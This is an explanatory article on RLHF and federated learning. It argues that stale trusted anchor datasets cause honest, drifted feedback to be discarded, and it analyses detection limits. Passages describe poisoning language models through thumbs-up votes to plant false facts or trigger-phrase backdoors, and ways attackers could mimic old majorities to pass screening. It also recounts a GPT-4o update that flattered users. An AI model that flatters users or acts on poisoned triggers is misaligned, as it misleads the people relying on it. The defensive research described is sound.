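# Outdated trusted preference data and the rejection of honest feedback

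## Human feedback, poisoning and trusted reference data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, most often the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Some of this feedback is careless or dishonest, so developers need a way to decide which of it to believe. One way is to compare new feedback with a small set of judgements whose source and honesty somebody has verified. But if people's preferences change after the developer has collected the set, honest new feedback will disagree with it, and a system that relies on the old set may discard that feedback as false.

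### Comparisons and reward models

Nobody can write down a formula for a tactful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF relies on that ability. In a pairwise preference comparison, a person reads a prompt and two replies, then picks one of the replies. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Someone tells a chatbot that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One reply bluntly tells them to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. A warmer reply says that this sounds stressful, then suggests a single run-through and a rest. If a rater picks the warmer reply, the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply together form one data point. The choice means only that the rater preferred that reply to the blunt one, and both could still be good answers or both poor.

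A comparison covers one prompt and two replies, while a chatbot in training produces millions of replies that no person will ever rate. Developers fill the gap with a reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra component, which takes a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and human choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

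P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two replies. Suppose the warm reply has a reward of 2 and the blunt one a reward of 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted probability that a rater will choose the warm reply is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

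Training infers the rewards from the raters' choices. The training procedure adjusts the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the warm reply has a reward of 2 and the blunt reply has a reward of 1, the penalty is 0.31 for a vote for the warm reply and 1.31 for a vote for the blunt one. The unexpected vote also has nearly three times as much effect on the gap between the two rewards as the expected one. A vote therefore influences a reward model most when it contradicts what the model has already learned, whether the vote is right or wrong. If 70 in every 100 raters keep choosing the warm reply, the gap settles at about 0.85.

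In the last step, the developer trains the chatbot to write replies that get high rewards, so any mistake in the reward model affects the chatbot's behaviour. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. DPO uses the same formula, so bad comparisons harm it too.

### Feedback after deployment

Developers must keep collecting comparisons as their models change. Writing style varies between models, and Lambert reports that comparisons work best when raters judge replies from the current family of models. Meta, for example, gathered the preference data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Much preference data comes from paid raters who follow written instructions, but users also supply feedback. Chat services let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or ask them to pick the better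 of two replies shown side by side. Some developers train on these votes, and others use them only to compare models.

The feedback loop can be very short. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, turns its users' reactions into reward signals and can release a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. In an account of an earlier model, Cursor called this approach unusual and said that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers, and released a new model every few months. Even at that slower pace, each release is a chance to add new feedback.

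Users' votes are cheap and plentiful, but a developer knows very little about the people who cast them. Even with paid annotators, the owner of a model usually lacks the full history of how its preference data was produced, as Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *POISONBENCH*. Anonymous votes come with even less of that history.

Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that a hostile user who can only send prompts and rate responses thumbs up or thumbs down can plant invented facts in a language model, such as the existence of a jungle animal called a "wag". Before the attack, the model favoured the false answer on 5% of the test questions. After training on 2,000 examples, a tenth of them supplied by the attacker, it favoured the false answer on 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a short general-knowledge benchmark hardly changed,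 so a routine check of overall quality would not have revealed the damage.

Adding more honest data reduced the effect only modestly. In a second experiment, with fake financial news, 1,000 poisoned examples raised the rate of false answers to 85% when mixed with 2,000 ordinary examples, and to 73% when mixed with 10,000. Hilel and colleagues tested only one fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, and used an existing dataset in place of honest users. Even in the run with 10,000 ordinary examples, the attacker supplied about one example in eleven, a share that one person would struggle to reach on a service with hundreds of millions of users. The experiments show that an attacker can poison a model through votes alone, but not how many votes it would take against a large commercial system.

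Feedback can also mislead when nobody is attacking. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Within days it was clear that the new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's fullest explanation, reports that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It noted that user votes sometimes favour the more agreeable reply. Before the release, trials with a small number of users had looked good, but some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly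 off. OpenAI relied on the user trials and later called that the wrong decision.

This is a company's early assessment of its own failure, and it does not isolate the votes as the cause, since the same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The votes were presumably honest, in that people liked the flattering replies when they saw them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI issued first, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. An established signal had been restraining a new stream of votes, and the trouble came when that restraint weakened. The episode supports keeping a steadier standard alongside the votes, but it does not show that the standard should never change. OpenAI also remarked that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year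 before, so the circumstances in which users judged its tone had changed.

### Drift, poisoning and noise

New feedback can depart from older data for three reasons that matter here, and they call for different responses.

Preference drift is a real change over time in what a population prefers. Individuals may change their minds, or the population may come to consist of different people. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, list new information, a changed audience and social or cultural influence among the causes. They also point out that the Bradley-Terry formula, as developers ordinarily use it, assumes that the rewards r(A) and r(B) do not depend on time. A training method built on this formula has to treat a change of preference as an error in the labels. Son and colleagues add a time t, so that the reward of a reply becomes r(A, t) and may differ from one month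 to the next. They simulated drift, for instance by switching from one automatic judge to another partway through a dataset, so their results are evidence about how drift would affect training, but not about how fast real users' preferences drift.

In data poisoning, someone submits deliberately false feedback to change what a system learns. A small amount can be enough, though the effect varies widely between models. Fu and colleagues altered 3% of the comparisons in a dataset so that models would mention a chosen brand or political topic whenever a question ended with a certain phrase. Averaged over four of these brands or topics, the rate of such mentions rose by less than one percentage point in the most resistant of 22 models and by about 82 points in the most susceptible.

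Random noise is unintended error. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) attributes it to annotation mistakes, limited expert involvement and other non-adversarial sources, and distinguishes it from labels that an adversary flips to steer a model towards a target. For example, a tired rater may click the wrong button, or a rater may skim both replies and guess.

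The example of the panicking presenter shows how similar the three can look. Suppose 30% of users in an older set of comparisons preferred the blunt reply. A year later, the developer collects 1,000 new votes on the same pair, and 400 of them favour the blunt reply. The figures below are calculated for illustration and do not come from any study.

| What happened | Users who really prefer the blunt reply | What else is in the batch | Votes for the blunt reply |
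|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 30% | Nothing | 300 of 1,000 |
| Preference drift | 40% | Nothing | 400 of 1,000 |
| Data poisoning | 30% | 143 false votes for the blunt reply | 400 of 1,000 |
| Random noise | 30% | Raters mark one vote in four the wrong way round | 400 of 1,000 |

A hundred extra votes for the blunt reply could mean that users have grown tired of sympathetic openings (drift), that someone with many fake accounts wants the chatbot to be ruder (poisoning), or that the button layout has changed and people misclick (noise). In each case, a reward model fitted to the new batch would cut the gap between the two replies from 0.85 to about 0.41. That cut would be correct under drift and a mistake under poisoning or noise. The developer cannot tell the cause from the vote total, and can tell even less from a single vote, because an honest vote for bluntness and a false one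 leave identical records.

### The trusted anchor

Judging a batch of feedback requires something from outside the batch. A trusted anchor, or anchor, is a small set of preference judgements whose source and honesty someone has verified, used as the standard for judging other feedback. Untrusted feedback is the large stream of judgements whose honesty nobody has checked. Anchors are small because verification is slow and expensive. Even ordinary paid comparisons can cost around half a million dollars for one of the smaller contracts, according to Lambert.

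In *CleanRM*, for example, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a few clean judgements to correct a much larger noisy set. They suggest that a developer can get the clean judgements by having experts audit selected items or by asking for repeated judgements on the same item. They need the clean set because, as earlier work had found, noisy feedback alone does not generally reveal how noisy it is. The table shows why. A batch with 40% blunt votes fits a population in which 40% want bluntness and nobody errs, but it fits equally well one in which 30% want it and a quarter of the votes are wrong. If a trusted figure puts the share who want bluntness at 30%, and if errors run equally in both directions and nobody is cheating, the error rate must be one in four.

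Much then depends on what the trusted figure measures. Pan and colleagues define noise as departure from a "true preference", and one of their examples, which is close to the presenter's case, compares a practical reply with an empathetic one. Both are appropriate, and a rater who values reassurance may choose the second "even when the true preference favors the former". Their scheme counts that rater's vote as noise, although it may be a sincere report of what the rater wants. They also give the true preference no date. This simplification is reasonable when the clean and noisy judgements come from the same months, but doubtful when they are years apart.

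An anchor records what a certain group of people preferred when they were asked, but the developer keeps using it as the standard while untrusted feedback arrives from current users. If their preferences have changed, their honest votes disagree with the anchor just as false or careless votes would, and a method that assumes the anchor is correct will discount them. In the example, the developer would attribute the hundred extra votes for bluntness to error, remove their effect, and return to the 30% of a year ago. The chatbot would continue to answer in a tone that fewer people want, and more votes of the same kind would not help, because the method would treat them as more noise. Giving up the anchor would let those votes count, but it would also remove a defence against attacks like the one Hilel and colleagues carried out. A developer who wants to keep that defence has to find out whether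 the anchor still describes the people it represents, without simply trusting the feedback that the anchor is there to check.

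## How trusted data is used to judge new feedback

A trusted anchor is usually too small to train a system on, but it can help extract useful information from a much larger untrusted set. Two lines of research outside RLHF use trusted data this way. Semi-verified learning uses it to choose between several possible readings of the untrusted data. FLTrust, a method for models that many devices train together, uses it to set how much weight each device's contribution gets. Both depend on the trusted data being up to date, though at different steps.

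### Choosing from a list of candidates

Suppose that a fraction α of the entries in a dataset are honest and the rest could be anything, including entries an adversary wrote to mislead. If α is one half or less, finding the truth looks impossible. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) explains that the false half could be a copy of the honest half with every value shifted, and then nothing in the data would show which half is honest.

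They found that a learner can still narrow the answer down. False entries that resemble the honest ones can change the result only slightly, and an algorithm can separate out those that differ a lot because they form their own group. The algorithm therefore returns a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. The guarantee weakens as honest entries become rarer. For estimating an average, the bound on the error grows roughly as 1/√α, where α is the honest share, so it roughly doubles if that share falls from 40% to 10%.

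Picking the right candidate takes outside information. In the semi-verified model, the learner also receives a few verified points, which come from the same distribution as the honest entries. Charikar and colleagues expect on the order of log m verified points to be enough to pick one candidate from a list of m. They state this informally, but a made-up example shows why so few are needed. Suppose the untrusted votes on a chatbot fit nine descriptions of what users want, only one of which is right. The right description predicts every verified comparison, while each wrong one has an even chance of predicting any given comparison. A wrong description then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of predicting all of ten verified comparisons, and the chance that any of the eight does so is below 1%. With 1,000 wrong descriptions, 17 comparisons keep that chance below 1%. Real users disagree, so no description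 would predict every comparison and the developer would need more comparisons, but the number would still grow slowly as the list got longer.

The anchor has to be current for this last step. The semi-verified model assumes that the verified points and the honest entries come from the same distribution, and it doesn't account for when they were collected. If users have changed since the developer collected the anchor, the list may well contain the right description of today's users, but comparing the descriptions with the anchor will select the one that best fits the earlier users.

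### Crowds with few reliable raters

How rare can honest raters be? Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, answer this for a crowd in which each rater judges only a few items. In their model, n items each have a true yes-or-no value, every rater judges r items chosen at random, and a good rater gets each one wrong with probability p. A learner can recover nearly all the true values if

α > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r

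and if it also has the true values of some randomly chosen items. When good raters judge ten items each and make no mistakes, they need to be only slightly more than 1 in 1,024 of the crowd. If they err one time in ten, the threshold rises to about 1 in 357.

The proof works by elimination. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers, and dishonest raters could hide the truth completely only by making all the patterns equally common. Above the threshold they cannot, because the good raters alone give the correct pattern more than a 1/1,024 share. Some other pattern must then fall below that share, and the algorithm rules it out. Repeating this for every set of ten items leaves a limited number of clusters of consistent answers, and the algorithm uses the verified items to identify the right cluster.

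The result shows what is possible in principle. The crowd must have more than n^r members, which is more than 10^20 people for 100 items and ten judgements each. The number of verified items needed does not depend on n, but for the fast version of the algorithm it grows with 2^(2r), which is about a million when r is ten. A slower method needs far fewer verified items.

Meister and Valiant illustrate the model with a company that holds an old market survey and, "long after the dataset is collected", wants to know what full-time students like. The survey did not record who was a student, so the company hires some students to rate a few products and uses their answers to infer from the survey what students think of the others. The trusted answers are newer than the untrusted ones, but the method needs the same assumption, that students hired today like what the students in the old survey liked.

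*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) uses trusted answers to test raters. Most of the raters may be hostile and working together, and the rest are honest but make occasional mistakes. If 80% are hostile and honest raters err at most 1% of the time, at most about 80.2% of the crowd can give the same wrong answer, so any answer with more support than that must be right. When no answer to an item has that much support, the algorithm asks a trusted source for the correct one and drops the raters who got it wrong. The number of questions to the trusted source does not grow with the size of the learning task, and the method also works for pairwise comparisons.

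Zeng and Shen's guarantee requires honest raters to err less often than α/16, where α is the honest fraction of the crowd. If a fifth of the crowd is honest, the limit is 1.25%. In the example of the panicking presenter, 30% of honest users preferred the blunt reply. A method that treats the majority preference as correct would count those votes as errors, giving an error rate far above the limit.

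Companies that buy ratings from crowds often use a simpler form of the same test. They mix questions with known answers into a rater's work and drop or down-weight raters who miss too many. On ten two-choice questions, a rater who guesses will get eight or more right only about 5% of the time, so even a short test catches most careless raters. However, the score affects all of a rater's answers, including those on subjects the test did not cover.

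Checking raters against known answers is reasonable when the questions are about facts. Zeng and Shen cite a finding that more than 60% of respondents confidently accepted Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania. The right answer, Harrisburg, will be the same next year. But a known answer about which reply people prefer reflects their preferences on a particular date. If those preferences have since changed, a rater can fail the question by answering honestly.

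### How FLTrust weighs contributions

In federated learning, phones or other devices, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client downloads the current model, trains it briefly on its own data and sends back only the change, called an update. An update is a long list of numbers, one for each adjustable number in the model, so it has a direction and a length. The server normally averages the updates and applies the result to the model. A dishonest client can send any update, and the server cannot inspect the data behind it.

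Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small clean dataset of its own, the root dataset, which does the job of an anchor. They use 100 examples by default. Google, they note, had employees type on its phone keyboard to create such a dataset for next-word prediction. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. The server trains the current model on the root dataset and obtains its own update, g₀.
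2. For each client's update gᵢ, the server computes the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server replaces negative values with zero, and the result is the client's trust score, TSᵢ.
3. The server stretches or shrinks every update to the length of g₀, so that nobody can gain influence by sending a huge one.
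4. The server averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores, and applies the average to the model.

As a formula, with ‖g‖ for the length of an update, the average is

g = Σ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σ TSᵢ

Take three clients whose updates lie at 30, 60 and 100 degrees to the server's own.

| Angle to g₀ | Cosine | Trust score | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 63% |
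| 60° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 37% |
| 100° | −0.17 | 0 | 0% |

In step 1, FLTrust assumes that the root dataset is current. The server recalculates g₀ in every round using the latest model, but always from the same examples. Suppose that the three updates lie in one plane, on the same side of g₀, and that a newer root dataset would turn g₀ by 20 degrees towards them. The angles become 10, 40 and 80 degrees, and the shares become 51%, 40% and 9%. The third client now affects the result, although its update is the same.

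FLTrust works well when the root dataset matches the clients' data. In one test on images of handwritten digits, Cao and colleagues made 20 of 100 clients malicious. Models trained with FLTrust misclassified 5% or 6% of the digits under each of five attacks, compared with 5% under no attack. Models trained with plain averaging misclassified up to 28% under the same attacks. A model trained only on the 100 root examples misclassified 21%, so learning from the clients' data made the model much more accurate.

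Cao and colleagues also prove that the final model stays within a certain distance of the best possible one, however many clients are malicious. The proof assumes that the root data and the clients' data are independent samples from the same distribution. It also assumes that the training objective is strongly convex, a mathematical condition that neural networks do not generally meet. Because the proof does not cover root data from a different distribution, evidence about that case has to come from experiments.

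### Experiments with mismatched root data

Cao and colleagues created a mismatch by putting too many examples of one class in the root dataset. With ten classes, such as the ten digits, a balanced root dataset has 10% of each. They raised one class's share in steps up to 100%, split the rest evenly among the other classes, and left the clients' data unchanged. The table gives the error rates for the digits and for CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of small colour photographs, when 20% of clients take part in an attack designed by Cao and colleagues specifically against FLTrust. Guessing would give an error rate of 90%.

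| Share of root dataset from one class | 10% (matched) | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 5% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 80% |
| Digits, under attack | 6% | 8% | 13% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, under attack | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% | 90% |

The rows without an attack are the most relevant to honest feedback because every client in them is honest. Only the root dataset changes from one column to the next, so the rise in error comes from the mismatch. On the photographs, a root dataset with 80% of its examples from one class made an otherwise sound system no more accurate than guessing. Cao and colleagues report the final error but not the trust scores of honest clients, so the experiment does not show exactly how this happened. The server may have given honest clients the wrong weights, or the skewed g₀ may have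 had an unsuitable length, which step 3 then imposed on every update.

The method also tolerated quite a lot of mismatch. When 40% of the root dataset came from one class, four times the balanced share, the error without an attack barely changed. But as the mismatch grew, the defence failed before ordinary learning did. When 60% came from one class, the error on the photographs rose by only 3 points without an attack but by 48 points with one. A developer who checked accuracy only when there was no attack would see little sign that the root dataset had stopped protecting the model.

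### Later work on the mismatch

Three papers from 2026 try to repair this weakness. Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) point out that FLTrust may distrust an honest client only because its data differs from the root dataset. For example, they suggest that people in Wisconsin and Alabama may type differently, while people within each state type much alike. Their method, *FoggyTrust*, sorts clients into groups, gives each group its own root dataset, runs FLTrust within each group and then combines the results.

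On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 33% to 52% under one attack and from 32% to 48% under another. The gain was under one percentage point with no attack, and FoggyTrust did slightly worse than FLTrust when malicious clients only mislabelled their data. As in the earlier experiments, the mismatch mattered most when an attacker exploited it. However, Rassou and Gonzalez could not reproduce the 82% accuracy that Cao and colleagues reported for FLTrust on this dataset without an attack. Their version reached 53%, so the comparison is between two fairly weak models.

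Rassou and Gonzalez also tested wildlife photographs from three African reserves with very different landscapes, though with only a short training run. Plain averaging beat both trust-based methods, even under attack. They suggest that changes in light, weather and camera position made the photographs within a single reserve too varied for one root dataset to represent. Separate root datasets also require more trusted examples. Ten groups with 100 examples each need 1,000, and when Rassou and Gonzalez instead divided 100 examples among ten groups, accuracy on the digits fell from 96% to 79%.

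In *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an outside organisation holds the root dataset and scores the updates. The method also changes how clients train, so that honest updates differ less from one another, and compares only the most important parts of each update. The paper also tests FLTrust on CIFAR-10 with half of the clients malicious. When the malicious clients sent random numbers, FLTrust lost 32 points of accuracy with evenly distributed data and 40 points with highly skewed data, where one class could supply 79% of the root dataset. Under two other attacks, the skew made a difference of less than two points, so the harm from a mismatch depends heavily on the attack.

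In the harshest test, where each client held images from only two classes, FL-OA's accuracy fell below 60% even without an attack, compared with 79% on the ordinary skewed data. It stayed below 60% even when the root dataset covered all ten classes. A broad root dataset is therefore not enough if every honest contributor differs sharply from the average. This is discouraging for preference data, because users' tastes vary a great deal.

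The audit by Zhang and colleagues removed clients whose updates strayed far from the majority even in runs with no malicious clients, so it was rejecting honest contributions for being unusual. They present this as an advantage that raised accuracy above plain averaging on highly skewed data. The gain is doubtful, because another of their tables lists plain averaging at 79.6% on CIFAR-10 and FL-OA at 79.5%.

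A third approach corrects unusual updates where FLTrust would discount them. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants who may behave arbitrarily), start from a method called DRAG. It replaces each update g with a blend of g and a reference direction r:

v = (1 − λ) · g + λ · (‖g‖ / ‖r‖) · r, where λ = c · (1 − cosine of the angle between g and r)

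The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly DRAG pulls updates toward the reference. With c at 0.5, an update at 60 degrees to the reference ends up at about 46 degrees, and one at 100 degrees ends up at about 38. The client that disagreed most is still included in the average, but DRAG changes its update so much that it aligns more closely with the reference than the update from the client that disagreed less.

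In DRAG, the reference is a running average of recent updates, so it changes as the clients change. Because attackers can manipulate this average, the attack-resistant version, BR-DRAG, takes its reference from a vetted root dataset instead. Xiao and colleagues prove that training with BR-DRAG converges even when clients' data differ and some clients are malicious. However, the reference no longer adapts to changes in the clients' data unless somebody renews the root dataset.

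### From groups to years

These experiments all vary the contents of the root dataset, but none varies its age. They are still the closest available tests of an outdated root dataset, because the trust score depends only on an angle. A client at 100 degrees gets no weight, whether its data differs because it comes from another place or from another year.

The most important limit of the analogy concerns the labels. A root dataset with too many photographs of trucks is unrepresentative, but its labels are still correct. When preferences drift, current users choose a different winner from the same pair of replies, so the labels in an old anchor no longer match their preferences. In that respect an old anchor is more like a poisoned root dataset, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge FLTrust may not withstand. An old anchor could therefore do more damage than the experiments suggest, although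 none of them tested one.

Testing before launch can reveal a mismatch between groups, which exists from the first day, but not one that develops later as users' preferences move away from the anchor. The experimenters could measure the damage because they had test images with correct labels. A developer who tests a chatbot against preferences collected at the same time as the anchor will find that the two agree, even if users' preferences have since changed. There is also no way to say how many months of preference change correspond to a root dataset with 80% of its examples from one class.

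FoggyTrust's remedy does not carry over directly either. It works because the groups exist at the same time, so a developer can collect a root dataset from each before training starts. A developer cannot sample next year's users today, and will have to collect new judgements next year to get an anchor that represents them.

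## How an outdated reference set rejects honest feedback

The simplest way to use an anchor is to test new raters against its known answers. If the population's preferences change, the test starts to drop honest raters, and it can drop most of them while the remaining feedback looks normal.

### A screening rule two years later

The figures in this example are illustrative. An anchor holds the majority's answers to a large number of comparisons. Each new rater answers 50 of them, mixed in with other work, and the developer rejects anyone who matches the anchor on 35 or fewer. Honest raters sometimes disagree with the majority or misclick, so suppose they match the anchor 80% of the time. They then average 40 matches, and about 6% of them match on 35 or fewer by chance. A rater who guesses averages 25 matches and passes about 0.1% of the time. On the day the developer collects the anchor,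 the rule rejects nearly all the guessers and few honest raters.

Two years later, preferences have shifted and honest raters match the anchor 65% of the time. Agreement has fallen by only 15 points, but the raters now average 32.5 matches, which is below the cutoff. The developer therefore rejects about 81% of them, even though they are as honest and careful as the earlier raters were.

Making the test longer, the usual fix for an unreliable test, makes things worse here. In the table, the cutoff stays at 70% of the comparisons.

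| Comparisons per rater | Developer rejects at | Rejected if raters match 80% of the time | Rejected if raters match 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 matches or fewer | 6% | 81% |
| 100 | 70 or fewer | 1% | 88% |
| 200 | 140 or fewer | under 0.1% | 94% |

Extra comparisons reduce the role of luck. About one in five of the raters whose preferences have moved pass the 50-comparison test by luck, but only about one in seventeen pass the 200-comparison test that way. The longer test measures each rater's distance from the anchor more precisely, but it doesn't measure the anchor's distance from the current population. When the drift is small, the longer test does help. If honest raters match 75% of the time, still above the cutoff, going from 50 to 200 comparisons cuts their rejection rate from 25% to 6%. A developer who tried the longer test while the anchor was fairly new would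 therefore see fewer honest raters rejected, but the effect would reverse once the match rate fell below 70%.

### When only half the raters change

People's preferences seldom all change together. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 honest raters still match the anchor 80% of the time, while the other 500 have changed so much that they match it only 50% of the time. The average is 65%, as before. About 470 of the unchanged raters pass the test, but on average fewer than one of the changed raters does, so almost everyone whose feedback the developer keeps holds the old view.

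The developer might then use the accepted feedback to check whether the anchor is still accurate. The accepted raters matched it on about 81% of the comparisons, the same rate as before anyone's preferences changed. The check shows no drift because the filter has already removed the raters whose preferences changed. If the developer recruits from the accepted raters to build a new anchor, it will have a recent date but still contain the old preferences.

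One sign of trouble outside the accepted data is that the developer now rejects 53% of raters, up from 6%. That is a good reason to keep a record of rejections, but the record doesn't show why they rose, since a flood of fake accounts would have the same effect. Softer methods have a milder form of the same weakness. FLTrust, for example, gradually reduces a contributor's weight as their disagreement with the reference set grows, so people whose preferences have changed lose some influence before they lose all of it.

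Attackers can pass this rule more often than honest raters just by giving the old majority's answers, which they can learn from the chatbot because the developer trained it to reproduce them. Suppose 50 attackers each copy the old majority on 45 of the 50 comparisons and lie about the five that matter to them. All 50 attackers pass. When the anchor is new, about 939 of 1,000 honest raters also pass, so the attackers make up 5% of the accepted raters. After honest raters' match rate has dropped to 65%, only about 188 of the 1,000 pass, and the same 50 attackers make up 21%.

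### Why the feedback cannot settle the matter

A more sophisticated algorithm could look at each rater's whole pattern of answers instead of counting matches, but it still could not distinguish drift from a good imitation of it. For example, half the raters in one population may have honestly changed, while in another nobody has changed but an attacker controls half the accounts and makes them answer as changed raters would. Any given pattern of answers is as likely in one population as in the other. An algorithm that uses only the answers must therefore treat both populations the same way, which will be wrong for one of them. Collecting more answers does not help, because the attacker can imitate those too.

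An attacker doesn't need to control half the accounts, because a smaller shift in preferences takes fewer votes to imitate. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If 30% of one population prefers the blunt reply and 40% of another does, the distance between the distributions of single votes is 0.10. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) includes a proof that an adversary who can alter a share of the samples equal to this distance, on average, can make data from one distribution look exactly like data from the other. To fake this ten-point shift in 1,000 votes, the attacker has to change about 100 from warm to blunt. A two-point shift takes about 20.

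The ambiguity is greater if a developer suspects tampering but does not know its direction. Suppose 350 of the 1,000 votes favour the blunt reply, and someone may have altered up to 50 votes. The honest figure could be as low as 300 or as high as 400. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) uses this kind of argument to show that no algorithm can reliably tell two honest distributions apart if the distance between them is at most twice the corrupted share.

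Poisoning is easier to detect in some other fields because the poisoned examples look different from honest ones. *ASSET* (2023), a method for finding training examples with hidden triggers, relies on Le Cam's bound. If poisoned and clean examples are equally common, the lowest error rate any detector can achieve is (1 − d) / 2, where d is the distance between their distributions. Examples with triggers do not occur naturally in clean data, so d is 1 and a perfect detector exists. A false preference vote, however, is a click that honest users also make. If an attacker's votes have the same distribution as those of honest users whose preferences have changed, d is 0 and no detector can do better than chance.

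Detectors of this kind also need a clean reference set. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) shows that poisoned items cannot be statistically interchangeable with clean data, and bases a practical test on this. But if the clean data are two years old and the population has changed since, honest new votes are not interchangeable with them either, so failing the test no longer implies poisoning.

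Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, study the same ambiguity on the scale of one person. An AI assistant that remembers its user's preferences reads a statement that contradicts its memory. The user may have had a change of mind, or an attacker may have planted the statement in a document that the assistant retrieved. Many systems decide by simple signals, such as how long ago something last confirmed the old preference and which channel the new statement came through. Hossain and colleagues prove that, for any rule that uses only these two signals, the following holds against the worst attacker:

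share of fakes accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − D

D is the smallest total variation distance an attacker can achieve between fakes and genuine changes on those two signals. If D is 0.4, a rule that rejects only 10% of genuine changes must accept at least half of the fakes. If D is 0, the share of genuine changes rejected and the share of fakes accepted add up to 1, whether the rule accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin.

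Their theorem also suggests a remedy, which is for the assistant to ask the user. If asking is not too burdensome and the answers are reliable enough, it beats every rule that doesn't ask. This works because the answer provides information that no analysis of the original statement could. The equivalent for a whole population is to return to people whose honesty has been verified and ask them again.

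### Original preferences or current ones

Under much of the theory of learning from bad feedback, the old answer would count as the correct one. In research on corruption-robust learning, an adversary may tamper with part of the feedback, and the goal is for the learner to do nearly as well as if no tampering had happened. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) states the usual convention that corruption affects only the feedback the learner sees, while the true losses determine its score. The attack-resistant training in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* similarly aims for the model the developer would have obtained from the original, unflipped labels.

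The convention is sensible when the feedback it treats as false is in fact false. With the hundred extra votes for the blunt reply, it favours a learner that stays at 30%, which is right if an attacker cast them and wrong if users have changed their minds. A developer who chooses a method therefore also chooses a standard, knowingly or not.

*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) gives a guarantee that shows what happens when a method built for corrupted feedback is applied to preferences that drift. The learner repeatedly offers a pair of options and sees which one wins. The true preferences stay fixed throughout, but an adversary may flip up to C of the results. When feedback arrives without delay, the learner's regret, the total value it loses by not offering the best option, grows roughly in proportion to √T + C over T rounds.

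Suppose a service collects 1,000 votes a month, and a change of taste turns 100 of them from warm to blunt. Those votes are honest, but they count as corrupted when measured against the old preferences. After a year, the total number of votes T is 12,000, √T is about 110, and the number of corrupted votes C is 1,200. Because C stays at a tenth of T, the guaranteed bound on average loss per round never approaches zero. The theory works for a limited amount of tampering, and a lasting change of preference is unlimited tampering under its definition.

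The choice of standard also matters little when the amount of corruption, C, is small. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) studies a learner that infers a person's goal from their choices. Judging the learner by the choices that best serve a fixed goal, instead of the choices the person actually made, adds at most about C to its regret. When people's goals change permanently, C grows with every round and the regret measured by the two standards diverges.

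*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) gives an extreme example of the separation. One option originally pays 1 at every step and the other pays 0, but at each step an adversary swaps the two payments with probability one half. The options are equally good on average when judged by the payments received, so the learner cannot choose wrongly. One option is always better when judged by the original payments, but the learner cannot find out which.

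### A tolerance that grows with age

A developer who keeps an anchor can at least account for its age. They can allow for as much disagreement as honest drift could have caused, and flag only feedback that disagrees more than that.

Suppose that honest raters matched the anchor at a rate m₀ when it was new, and that a recent batch of feedback matches it at a rate m. Two things can separate these rates without any dishonesty. Chance does so in any finite batch, by an amount s. Drift can add at most δ a month, where δ is the assumed drift rate, so it adds at most δa to an anchor that is a months old. The developer therefore flags the batch only if

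|m₀ − m| > s + δa

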